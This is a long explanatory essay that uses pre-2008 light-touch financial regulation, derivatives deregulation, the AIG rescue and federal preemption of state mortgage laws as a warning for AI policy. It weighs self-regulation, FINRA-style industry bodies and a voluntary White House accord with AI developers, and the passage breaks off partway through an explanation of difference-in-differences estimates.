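# Light-Touch Financial Regulation and Industry Capture Before 2008 as a Warning for AI Policy

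## How derivatives escaped regulation, and what the official inquiry concluded

In the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, US financial regulation was largely light-touch, with few binding rules and little supervision, on the view that firms and markets would correct their own mistakes. Writers on AI policy cite those years when they argue against self-regulation by AI developers, federal laws that block state rules, and industry influence over regulators. Much of the argument rests on the private trade in derivatives and on the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 (CFMA), which kept most of that trade outside federal commodities and securities regulation.

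### Derivatives and credit default swaps

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a loan, an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and pays if either defaults. In an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative, two parties agree on the terms privately, without an exchange, and each depends on the other to pay. Companies use such contracts to offset risks they already carry, known as hedging, and to bet on the prices of things they don't own.

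The credit default swap (CDS) is the OTC derivative most discussed in accounts of the 2008 crisis. One party pays a regular fee, and the other promises to cover the loss if a borrower fails to repay a debt. A CDS resembles insurance, except that before 2008 the seller did not have to hold reserves as an insurer would, and the buyer did not have to own the debt.

In a hypothetical example, a bank owns a mortgage security worth $100 million and pays an insurer $200,000 a year for a CDS on it. The insurer sets nothing aside because the security has the top credit rating and default looks remote. But the contract requires the insurer to give the bank cash collateral equal to any fall in the security's market price, as a guarantee that it can pay later. House prices then drop, and the security's price falls to $70 million. The bank can immediately demand $30 million, equal to 150 years of fees,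 even though the security has not defaulted. An insurer with a hundred such contracts would earn $20 million a year in fees but have to find $3 billion in collateral within days.

### From the 1993 exemption to the 2000 Act

Federal law covered futures contracts, in which the parties fix today the price of a later sale, long before swaps existed. The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 required certain agricultural futures to be traded on regulated exchanges. In 1974 Congress extended the law to futures on almost anything and created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to enforce it. In the most common kind of swap, two parties exchange interest payments, one fixed and one varying with the market. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, dated the first over-the-counter (OTC) derivative to 1981.

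It was unclear whether swaps legally counted as futures. If they did, swaps agreed off an exchange were illegal, and a losing party might refuse to pay. The CFTC eased this worry in 1989 by stating that it would leave most swaps alone. Congress gave it formal power to grant exemptions in 1992, and in January 1993 the agency exempted swaps between sophisticated parties, provided that each contract was individually negotiated and its terms were not standardized. Within a few years, this condition suited the market poorly. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* recounts that master agreements from the industry's trade association had made many swaps alike. Lockwood (2020), in *From bombs to boons*, argues that these private rules also helped hold off public regulation by suggesting that the market could govern itself.

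Soon after the exemption, in 1994, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble lost $157 million on interest-rate derivatives, and Orange County, California, went bankrupt after much larger losses. The same year, the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that derivatives could spread trouble from one financial firm to others.

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. In May 1998 the agency published a concept release, a request for comment before any rule exists, on whether its treatment of OTC derivatives needed to change. Within hours Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a joint statement of "grave concerns", according to the teaching case *Lessons Learned?*. They and other officials asked Congress to stop the CFTC from acting. Greenspan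 testified that contracts negotiated privately by professionals needed no regulation beyond the existing oversight of the dealers' safety and soundness.

Two months after that testimony, in September 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly defaulted. According to *Deregulation* (Born 2011), it held $1.25 trillion of OTC derivatives on less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York judged that a failure would endanger the financial system and organized a rescue by fourteen of the fund's trading partners. Congress still passed the moratorium on CFTC rules a few weeks later.

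In November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the heads of the main financial agencies, recommended that Congress exclude most over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives from the Commodity Exchange Act. Its reasons had some force. Doubt about whether contracts were enforceable endangered the firms that held them, and the group expected legal certainty to reduce risk across the system. It also held that sophisticated parties needed less protection than the public. Congress enacted the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (CFMA) in December 2000 as part of a year-end spending bill.

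The Act excluded individually negotiated swaps from the Commodity Exchange Act, including its anti-fraud provisions, when both parties were institutions or wealthy individuals. It also took swaps out of the legal definition of a security and overrode state gambling laws that might have voided the contracts. The SEC could still pursue fraud and manipulation in swaps tied to the price of securities, and bank supervisors still examined the banks that dealt in derivatives. But as Gensler testified, nobody had expressly regulated the banks' derivatives business, and dealers that belonged to insurers or investment banks faced light regulation at best.

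### The market's growth and the rescue of AIG

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) in 2009 to explain the crisis, and it reported in January 2011. According to its report, the over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives market grew from $95 trillion in 2000 to $672 trillion in 2008. Those are notional amounts, the value of the loans or securities underlying the contracts, and most of that money never changes hands. The market value of the contracts was far smaller but also rose steeply, from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion. Credit default swaps grew fastest, from $6.4 trillion in notional amount at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007.

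American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had sold CDS protection on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. It had neither set aside reserves nor hedged, because its managers believed they would never have to pay. As in the invented example, the securities fell in price and the buyers called for collateral. A downgrade of AIG's own credit rating in September 2008 brought more calls and left the company unable to borrow the cash in the markets. The government ultimately committed more than $180 billion to AIG's rescue. According to Gensler, $60 billion of the first $90 billion passed straight through AIG to other financial firms.

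### What the commission concluded

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It blamed widespread failures of regulation, reckless management at large financial firms, heavy borrowing, collapsing mortgage standards and the agencies that gave bad securities top ratings. It also faulted the government's inconsistent response once the panic began. It described the 2000 legislation on derivatives as "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

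The commission concluded that derivatives did damage in three ways. First, CDS protection reassured investors who might otherwise have avoided mortgage securities, which kept money flowing into bad loans. Second, CDS made possible synthetic collateralized debt obligations, which contain no mortgages, only bets on mortgage securities. Because several such bets could be placed on one security, a single default could cause losses many times over. Third, when the panic came, millions of contracts tied the large firms together in ways that neither regulators nor the firms could see.

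The regulator lacked legal power over derivatives, but the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 let the Federal Reserve set standards for mortgages from every lender in the country. The Fed had reports of abusive and careless lending from consumer advocates, lenders and its own staff. Sheila Bair, who was at the Treasury in 2001 and later led the federal deposit insurer, told the commission that simple rules then, such as a duty to document a borrower's income, could have done a lot to stop the bad lending. The Fed declined to write effective rules. Born records that Ben Bernanke, its later chairman, described this to the commission as the Fed's most severe failure of the episode.

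The commission treated the mortgage case as typical. It rejected the view that regulators had been powerless, and wrote that they had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Its other examples included the New York Fed, which could have restrained Citigroup, and the SEC, which could have required more capital at the big investment banks.

The SEC example supports the commission's complaint about unused power. A 2004 program gave the SEC a view of investment banks' parent companies that it had previously lacked, yet the agency's own inspector general found that staff saw warning signs at the investment bank Bear Stearns and did not act on them. Several prominent economists have also written that the 2004 rule behind the program let investment banks raise their leverage, the ratio of assets to the owners' capital, from 12 to 1 to 30 or 40 to 1. Mahoney (2018), in *Deregulation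 and the Subprime Crisis*, shows that this confuses two measures. The 12 to 1 figure came from a test for brokerage subsidiaries, which the largest firms did not use, and the higher figures describe whole companies. On a consistent measure, average leverage at the five big investment banks fell from 39 to 1 in 1988 to 29 to 1 in 2006.

### The dissents

The commission split along party lines. The six commissioners appointed by the Democratic leaders Nancy Pelosi and Harry Reid supported the conclusions, as Hennessey notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed*, and the four Republicans dissented. Congress had already enacted the main legislative response, the Dodd-Frank Act, which brought OTC derivatives under regulation. At the House Committee on Financial Services' 2011 hearing, *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Republican members complained that Congress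 had passed the act months before the inquiry reported.

Three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), argued in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that US deregulation could not explain what happened in other countries. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, some of them larger, and several of these countries financed mortgages quite differently. Large financial firms failed in Iceland, Germany, Spain and Britain, many of them under stricter rules than American firms faced. They therefore listed a worldwide glut of cheap credit first among ten causes, and rejected both "too little regulation" and "too much regulation" as explanations.

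This is a serious objection to any account that looks only at Washington, but it has less force against the specific claim about derivatives. Gensler knew of no major country that had directly regulated the OTC market in nearly thirty years, and Britain had made all financial derivatives legally enforceable in 1986. Without a country that regulated derivatives to compare with, the international record cannot show what regulating them would have done. Hennessey and his two fellow dissenters also attributed AIG's failure, and the irresponsible lending of the mortgage company Countrywide, partly to ineffective regulation and supervision.

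Peter Wallison, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote his own dissent. He argued that government housing policy had inflated the bubble, chiefly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), on RealClearMarkets, he complained that the majority had produced a narrative of the crisis but no coherent account of its cause. The commission had investigated his theory and found that loans the two companies bought or guaranteed went bad far less often than loans that other financial firms packaged into securities. It also found that the companies' own mortgage securities essentially held their value, and that the companies had followed Wall Street into risky lending. It concluded that they contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

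### Whether the 2000 Act caused the crisis

Stout (2011), in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, went well beyond the commission and argued that the CFMA was the main cause of the crisis. By Stout's account, courts had for centuries refused to enforce a derivative unless at least one party was hedging a real risk. Speculators who wanted to be sure of payment had to use exchanges, which required deposits and guaranteed performance. The Commodity Exchange Act reinforced that arrangement, and the exemptions of 1989 to 1993, followed by the CFMA, dismantled it. As evidence of the effect, Stout notes that all the subprime mortgages in the country came to about $1.3 trillion, too little to explain a collapse that destroyed nearly $11 trillion of household wealth, and infers that something must have multiplied the losses.

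Mahoney replies that the Act mostly confirmed what regulators were already doing. In the mid-1990s, a lawyer would have told a banker that a new CDS did not have to trade on an exchange or be registered as a security. After 2000, the lawyer's advice would have changed only on liability for fraud under the commodities law, from "probably not" to "no". Gensler, who wanted derivatives regulated and regretted not having done more in 2000, also described the Act as confirming existing practice.

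The growth figures support Mahoney's account of the timing. Stout cites official estimates of $12.1 trillion for the OTC market in 1994 and $88 trillion at the end of 1999. The two counts come from different bodies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the market grew about as much in the roughly five years before the Act as in the seven and a half years after it. That pattern fits a gradual loosening that began with the exemptions better than a sudden break in 2000. It doesn't show whether the same is true of credit default swaps, which were a small market until after the Act.

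AIG's case is harder for both sides to explain. Stout had made an earlier version of the argument in *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009). In a reply in the same issue of the magazine *Regulation*, the finance professor Craig Pirrong pointed out that most of AIG's customers were banks hedging securities they owned. If so, courts would have enforced AIG's contracts under the old common-law rule, and Stout's remedy would not have changed the most notorious case. Stout answered that AIG and the investment bank Goldman Sachs had traded swaps on bonds that neither of them owned. Mahoney adds that AIG lost less on CDS than on mortgage securities it had bought through a separate business, which lent out AIG's own securities for cash. Even a clearinghouse might have demanded little money up front, since the securities AIG insured had top ratings and almost no history of default.

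That last argument assumes that a regulator or clearinghouse would have trusted the ratings as AIG did. That assumption may be right, given how other supervisors behaved in those years. If so, it is a reason to doubt the regulators' judgment, but it does not support the view that the market was safe without them.

A rival explanation for the scale of the collapse is a run on short-term loans. Banks had pledged mortgage securities as collateral for these loans, many of which were renewed every night. When lenders began to doubt the collateral, they stopped renewing, the banks had to sell the securities, and the sales pushed prices down for everyone. Such a run can turn modest losses into a panic even without derivatives. The swaps written on Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, covered $72 billion of its debt, but only $5.2 billion changed hands when they were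 settled, because most of the positions offset one another. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also found that losses on synthetic mortgage securities were small compared with losses on ordinary assets. On this evidence, Stout's claim that the CFMA was both necessary and sufficient for the crisis is too strong, and the commission's finding that derivatives contributed significantly is easier to defend.

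A writer on AI policy who says that deregulation caused the 2008 crisis is therefore taking one side in an unresolved dispute. Narrower claims are safer. Congress stopped the only agency that was asking questions about OTC derivatives, just weeks after LTCM's near-failure had shown why those questions mattered. Ten years later, a month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures the bank's derivatives had created. Even Mahoney grants that rigorous reporting rules would have made the big dealers' positions easier to see, though he doubts this would have changed the crisis much.

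The claim about mortgages is even better supported, since the majority and three of the four dissenters agreed that ineffective regulation had let dangerous lending flourish. It also complicates the analogy's usual use as an argument for passing a law, because a 1994 law had already given the Federal Reserve power to regulate mortgage lending.

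## Trusting firms to police themselves

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, opposed rules for derivatives and doubted that new curbs on mortgage lending would work. Both positions rested on a theory of how markets discipline firms, and writers on AI policy now cite that theory's failure as a reason not to let AI developers police themselves.

### Greenspan's theory

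In theory, a bank's shareholders have good reason to insist on careful lending, because they lose their money before depositors do if loans go bad. The firms that trade with the bank, its counterparties, also watch it, because they lose money if it cannot pay. A counterparty that sees too much risk can demand collateral, charge more or take its business elsewhere. Greenspan called this checking "counterparty surveillance". He wrote in 2008 that, in his experience, bank loan officers understood their counterparties far better than bank regulators did. On this view, private discipline could take the place of most rules.

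John Snow, Treasury Secretary from 2003 to 2006, thought that rules could make matters worse, because traders might treat government oversight as a seal of approval and stop checking for themselves. Both men opposed bills to regulate energy derivatives, even after the energy company Enron had collapsed and state investigators had found that it manipulated power prices.

### What Greenspan conceded

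On October 23, 2008, five weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, Greenspan testified at a House hearing chaired by Henry Waxman. The transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), records Waxman reading out Greenspan's old statements against regulating derivatives and asking whether he had been wrong. Greenspan replied, "Partially," and then said, "I made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations", banks above all, would lead them to protect their own shareholders. He said he had found "a flaw in the model" by which he understood the world. He answered "Precisely" when Waxman suggested that this meant his ideology was not working.

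Greenspan conceded less in this exchange than people often suggest when they quote it as a full recantation. He maintained that derivatives markets were working well except for credit default swaps, and when asked whether derivatives in general needed oversight, he named only those swaps. On mortgages, he said he had doubted that the curbs urged by a fellow Fed governor, Edward Gramlich, would succeed, and had assumed that a board subcommittee would bring forward any proposal it thought worthwhile. He did not know how significant or permanent the flaw was. He called for one substantial new rule, which would require firms that package loans into securities to keep a meaningful share of them. But he expected frightened investors to restrain the markets far more than any new regulation would.

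Greenspan was more defensive before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in April 2010. He said he had been right 70 percent of the time and wrong 30 percent, and that Congress would have reined in the Fed if it had tried to slow lending while home ownership was rising. He also argued that regulators are poor at predicting crises and should rely on rules that don't depend on forecasts, such as higher capital and collateral requirements.

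### Why private discipline failed

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If a failure costs more than that, creditors, taxpayers and people who never dealt with the firm bear the rest, so the owners have little reason to take those losses into account. Counterparties also watch a firm less closely if they expect a rescue. Much of the government's early rescue money for AIG went straight on to other financial firms, which on Greenspan's theory should have been watching AIG.

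Managers' interests also differ from owners'. The hypothetical insurer described earlier collected $20 million a year in fees before the calls for collateral came. If its managers had taken a tenth of the fees as bonuses, they would have received $10 million over five years and would not have had to give it back. Greenspan described a similar problem in mortgages, where firms sold loans on so quickly that they had no incentive to check their quality. But pay cannot be the whole explanation, because the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman held large stakes in their firms and lost most of what they still held, although they had already taken out large sums.

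Even a firm with the right incentives can misjudge the risk of a rare loss. Greenspan told the committee that banks' risk models generally used data from only the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria. Models fitted to periods of stress would have shown that banks needed much more capital.

A firm that judges the risk correctly can still lose to its competitors. A lender that tightened its standards in 2005 lost customers immediately, while any reward for caution was years away. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, said in July 2007 that as long as the music was playing, the bank had to get up and dance. Each firm may know that the risk is growing and still be unable to stop alone, so better information does not solve this problem, but a rule that binds every competitor can.

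### The SEC's voluntary program

From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest investment banks through its Consolidated Supervised Entities program. No law let the agency regulate the banks' parent companies, so it needed their consent. The banks had reason to agree, since European law was about to require supervision of whole financial groups, and a bank that joined could use its own risk models to calculate how much capital its brokerage business needed.

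By late September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had sold itself to a commercial bank, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to do the same. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, then closed the program. At Waxman's hearing a month later, Cox said a lesson of the crisis was that "voluntary regulation of financial conglomerates does not work" and asked Congress for legal authority over such firms.

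The episode is weaker evidence against voluntary supervision than that sentence suggests. Cox also faulted the program's capital standards, which were borrowed from commercial banking, and noted that they had proved insufficient even at commercial banks, where compliance was mandatory. The SEC's staff had also not acted on the warning signs at Bear Stearns. A mandatory program with the same standards and staff might have failed too.

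### From banks to AI developers

Larry Elliott, then economics editor of the *Guardian*, made an early comparison between light-touch finance and AI in a 2023 column, and others have since made it in more detail. Cornell Policy Review's *The Perils of Self-Regulation* recalls that banks assured regulators they were managing credit default swaps well, and describes AI companies' voluntary ethics programs as more like reputational insurance than real safeguards.

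The argument from competition applies most directly to AI. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the same pressure, OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. Thomas also expects AI developers to give too little weight to lawsuits over a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed what they could pay. The developers' own losses would be limited, and the public would bear the rest, as AIG's rescuers did.

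Philipp Paech, a financial law scholar at the London School of Economics, examines these parallels in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD. He writes that before 2008 a "shadow banking" sector of about $60 trillion did much of what banks do, almost entirely out of regulators' sight. AI supervisors face a similar gap because companies disclose how their systems work only partially, late or not at all. Paech therefore wants reporting duties in place before a crisis, powers to act on risks before they cause harm, and emergency plans written in advance. Officials had to improvise when Bear Stearns and Lehman collapsed, but in 2023 they had procedures ready for Silicon Valley Bank and handled its failure in a comparatively orderly way.

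Paech's emphasis on visibility applies better to derivatives than to mortgages. The Fed had ample reports of bad mortgage lending and still wrote no effective rules, so disclosure helps only if officials are willing to act on it.

### The "FINRA for AI" proposals

Much of the 2026 debate concerned a middle course between trusting companies and regulating them directly. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency, in this case the SEC. Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities. It has more than 3,000 members and a $1.3 billion budget from industry fees. It can fine or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

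Thomas proposed an AI version in April, in the legal publication *Lawfare*. If every leading developer had to obey the same safety rules, none would lose business by being careful, and the law could exempt their cooperation on safety from antitrust rules. Industry experts would draft the rules. Minor changes could take effect at once, but the supervising agency could reverse them. The proposal would cover only catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own.

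The idea spread quickly. In June, Google published a plan with the same structure. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body with industry funding and federal supervision, and wanted it running by the end of the year. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and vet the safety of models with industry input. The government had recently used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5, and neither officials nor developers seemed satisfied with such improvised measures.

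Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, then filled in details that these plans had left open:

- Membership would cover developers of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, until the supervising agency could replace this threshold with a test of what models can do.
- Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three.
- If the SRO failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could impose its own.
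- Models would have to pass safety tests before use, even those that a company kept for itself.
- A charge on providers of computing power would pay for the body, so that no single developer controlled its funding.

The record of self-regulatory organizations (SROs) in finance gives this plan some support. Cox told Waxman's committee that the regulation of brokerage firms, which SROs share with the SEC, and the protection of the firms' customers had both worked during the crisis. But the same system failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who hid a vast fraud among thousands of brokers. Thomas expects closer scrutiny in AI, where the SRO would have perhaps a dozen members. Each would also have far more political weight than a typical broker.

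*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), a Cato Institute paper, objects that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) do not stay self-regulating. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun that it would keep behind the door and hope never to use. Gaps appeared, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules and to impose its own. Constitutional law also leads to more federal control, because Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power unless the government controls its use. In a recent case, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. More federal control satisfies the courts but brings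 back the delays that an SRO was supposed to avoid.

Frazier would therefore split the work among several smaller bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biological risks, each under an agency that already has expertise in its field. The bodies would develop tests and audit companies. A federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a model.

Frazier accepts that some of the drift toward federal control was justified. To someone who distrusts self-regulation, the 1975 reform looks like a fix, because Congress added public control where private control had fallen short. The history mainly weakens the hope that a self-regulatory organization would stay fast.

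Other critics feared that an SRO would bring too little public control. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts an SRO in a narrow role but not as a substitute for public oversight. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, from the same institute, argues that AI companies are using alarm about their own technology to seek more room to regulate themselves, and wants workers and civil society involved in oversight. Steele's position is compatible with much of Thomas's design, which gives the supervising agency the last word, but it conflicts more sharply with a body that has no legal basis.

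The administration created neither. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft order for an AI SRO during the summer, but it stalled. An executive order could have done only part of the job anyway. Thomas thinks legislation is essential to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that SROs will play a leading part in US AI governance and identifies antitrust law as the main limit on them.

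### The White House accord

In late September 2026, the White House announced a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, indicates that the agreement is morally rather than legally binding.

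The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

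In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also from Cato, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Outside auditors go beyond Greenspan's theory, which relied on a firm's owners and trading partners. But the accord, which lets each company hire its own auditor, asks for less than the SEC's 2004 program, in which government examiners inspected the banks. And since a company can leave without legal penalty, the accord doesn't remove the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals.

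### The case against the comparison

Banks in 2008 were among the most closely regulated businesses in America. Tom Davis, the senior Republican at Waxman's hearing, blamed the crisis on a "mishmash of regulations and regulators", each with too narrow a view. Government backing had also weakened market discipline. Deposit insurance gave savers little reason to check on their banks, and investors lent cheaply to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they expected the government to stand behind them. A defender of Greenspan can therefore argue that the crisis never tested real market discipline. AI developers have no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend to them in an emergency, so their investors should be more watchful.

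This objection is strong against anyone who describes pre-2008 finance as a free market, but weaker on the points that matter most for AI. AIG's derivatives business and the investment banks' parent companies faced much lighter rules than ordinary banks, and they were at the center of the panic. Watchful investors would also protect only their own money. They could price the risk that an AI company goes bankrupt and still ignore most of the harm its model might do to other people.

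Critics also point out that regulators understood banking far better than anyone yet understands AI. Banks fail in familiar ways, through bad loans, falling asset prices or runs. AI involves "unknown unknowns", in the words of an INSEAD Knowledge article, and a wider gap between what companies know and what regulators know. In finance, capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. AI has no equivalent, so Greenspan's later preference for rules that need no prediction is harder to apply to AI. Paech adds that financial supervisors after 2008 could agree that their goal was stability, while governments disagree about how to balance privacy, competition, free expression and innovation in digital markets.

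Such ignorance makes early rules risky. A rule written for one generation of models may need substantial revision for the next, and the public rarely notices the useful products that a bad rule delays. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but by May 2026, as Paech notes, lawmakers had agreed to delay its strictest duties for high-risk systems, in some cases to 2028. A critic would say that legislators acted before they knew enough. Paech instead concludes that business practices become harder to change with every year of delay. The best answer to the critics is to begin with duties that require little foresight, such as reporting accidents and test results, and leave detailed standards to a body that can revise them quickly. This would not stop a dangerous release by itself, but it would reduce the ignorance that makes stronger rules risky.

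The internet is the most attractive precedent for defenders of light-touch AI regulation. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. The next year the Clinton administration said in its framework for electronic commerce that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies went on to dominate the industry. Defenders of a light touch ask why a policy that worked so well for the internet should not work for AI.

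One reply is that the policy left problems with privacy and market power that governments are still trying to fix. The precedent is also weakened by the fact that the same administration opposed new rules for derivatives in the same years and for much the same reasons, so a light touch preceded both a thriving industry and a financial disaster. An important difference is that the losses from the crash in mortgage securities spread to people who had never bought one, whereas most of the cost of the crash in internet stocks after 2000 fell on shareholders who had chosen the risk, and the banking system survived.

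By that measure, the internet is a fair guide to many ordinary AI products, whose failures mostly hurt the company and customers who can go elsewhere. It is a poor guide to the catastrophic risks that Thomas's SRO would cover, because most victims of an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid would never have dealt with the developer.

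## Federal law that blocks state rules

When companies fail to police themselves and Congress writes no rules, states can still act unless federal law overrides state law, which is called preemption. Preemption removed state rules for the swaps market in 2000 and for mortgage lending by national banks in 2004. Opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws can cite both cases, but the mortgage case is much better evidence.

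### Gambling laws and the swaps market

Bucket shops, common around 1900, took bets on the price of stocks or grain. The customer seemed to be placing an order with a broker, but the shop bought nothing. It paid out if the customer guessed right and kept the money otherwise. Many states banned bucket shops, some with laws broad enough to void any contract settled by paying the difference between two prices, as most swaps are.

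The CFMA stopped states from applying laws on gambling or bucket shops to the swaps it excluded from federal commodities law, but it still let them pursue swaps dealers under general anti-fraud law. According to a CFTC court brief reproduced in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026), Congress had given similar protection in 1992 to swaps that the agency exempted, and the CFMA extended that protection.

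The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that deregulation had barred the states from regulating AIG's credit default swaps. That is hard to reconcile with the clause itself, which names gambling and bucket shops but not insurance. New York's insurance department had also limited its own role in June 2000, six months before Congress acted, by deciding that a credit default swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss.

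New York's decision left open the status of swaps whose buyers owned the debt, and according to Craig Pirrong, most of AIG's customers did. In September 2008 the state's insurance department announced that it would start treating such contracts as insurance, but it shelved the plan two months later as federal regulators prepared to act. A more determined state regulator might therefore have been able to demand reserves from AIG, although the subsidiary that sold the swaps worked mainly from Connecticut and London. The CFMA made such an attempt less likely, but states had shown little interest in making one.

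Another reason the clause is a weak precedent for AI is that Congress removed a legal threat to the market rather than a working system of state supervision. Bucket-shop laws could void a swap, but they did not require anyone to hold capital or report exposures.

### The rule for national banks

North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had such laws in force. Among other things, these laws restricted prepayment penalties and loans made without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Prepayment penalties are fees for paying off a loan early, and they can trap a borrower in an expensive loan. A 1994 federal law also restricted abusive terms, but only on very high-cost loans, which made up about 1 percent of the subprime market.

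In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most of the state laws. The Office of Thrift Supervision had done the same for federally chartered savings institutions in 1996.

In the text accompanying its rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals*, the OCC argued that credit had become a national market. Banks now lent across state lines and online. Forty million Americans moved house each year and expected their bank accounts and loans to move with them. Conflicting local rules raised costs, which banks absorbed, passed on to customers or avoided by withdrawing a product. Six banks reported spending about $44 million to prepare for a single California law on credit card warnings. Another bank needed 250 days of programming to adapt one computer system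 to lending laws in three states and the District of Columbia.

The OCC's most striking example was Georgia, where investors stopped buying certain mortgages and many lenders stopped making loans after the state passed a strict lending law. The agency concluded that even one state's law could hurt both banks and borrowers.

The OCC also added two federal standards. National banks could not make consumer loans based mainly on the collateral's foreclosure value, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. They also could not engage in unfair or deceptive practices as defined by existing federal trade law. The agency argued that its examiners could punish abusive banks without burdening responsible ones.

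McCoy and Engel (2012), in *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection*, call this rule "toothless". Many state laws had let borrowers sue over a violation or raise it as a defense against foreclosure, and state attorneys general could enforce those laws. Under the OCC's rule, a borrower with a complaint about a national bank had to rely largely on the agency. Federal regulators mostly responded to risky lending with advisory guidance, which they could choose not to enforce.

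The regulators also had a financial reason to be lenient, because banks could choose between state and federal charters and the OCC was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. JPMorgan Chase, with $649 billion in assets, switched to a national charter in 2004, and HSBC switched at about the same time. The timing is consistent with banks seeking lighter rules, but a bank operating in many states had other reasons to want a single regulator.

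### How economists measured the effect

Risky lending was rising almost everywhere in 2004, so comparing national banks before and after the OCC's rule would overstate the rule's effect. Economists instead used difference-in-differences, a method that uses lenders the rule did not cover to estimate what would have happened without it.

Suppose that, in a state with a predatory-lending law, national banks put prepayment penalties in 20 percent of their loans before the rule and 35 percent after it. Other lenders in the state, which still have to obey the law, go from 30 percent to 35 percent. Their 5-point rise suggests that market conditions would have caused part of the national banks' 15-percentage-point rise even without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is the remaining 10 points.

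That estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. A state with no predatory-lending law can be used to check this, because the rule made little difference there. If the figure for national banks in that state also rose 3 points more than the figure for other lenders, something besides the rule caused that difference, and the estimate falls to 7 points.

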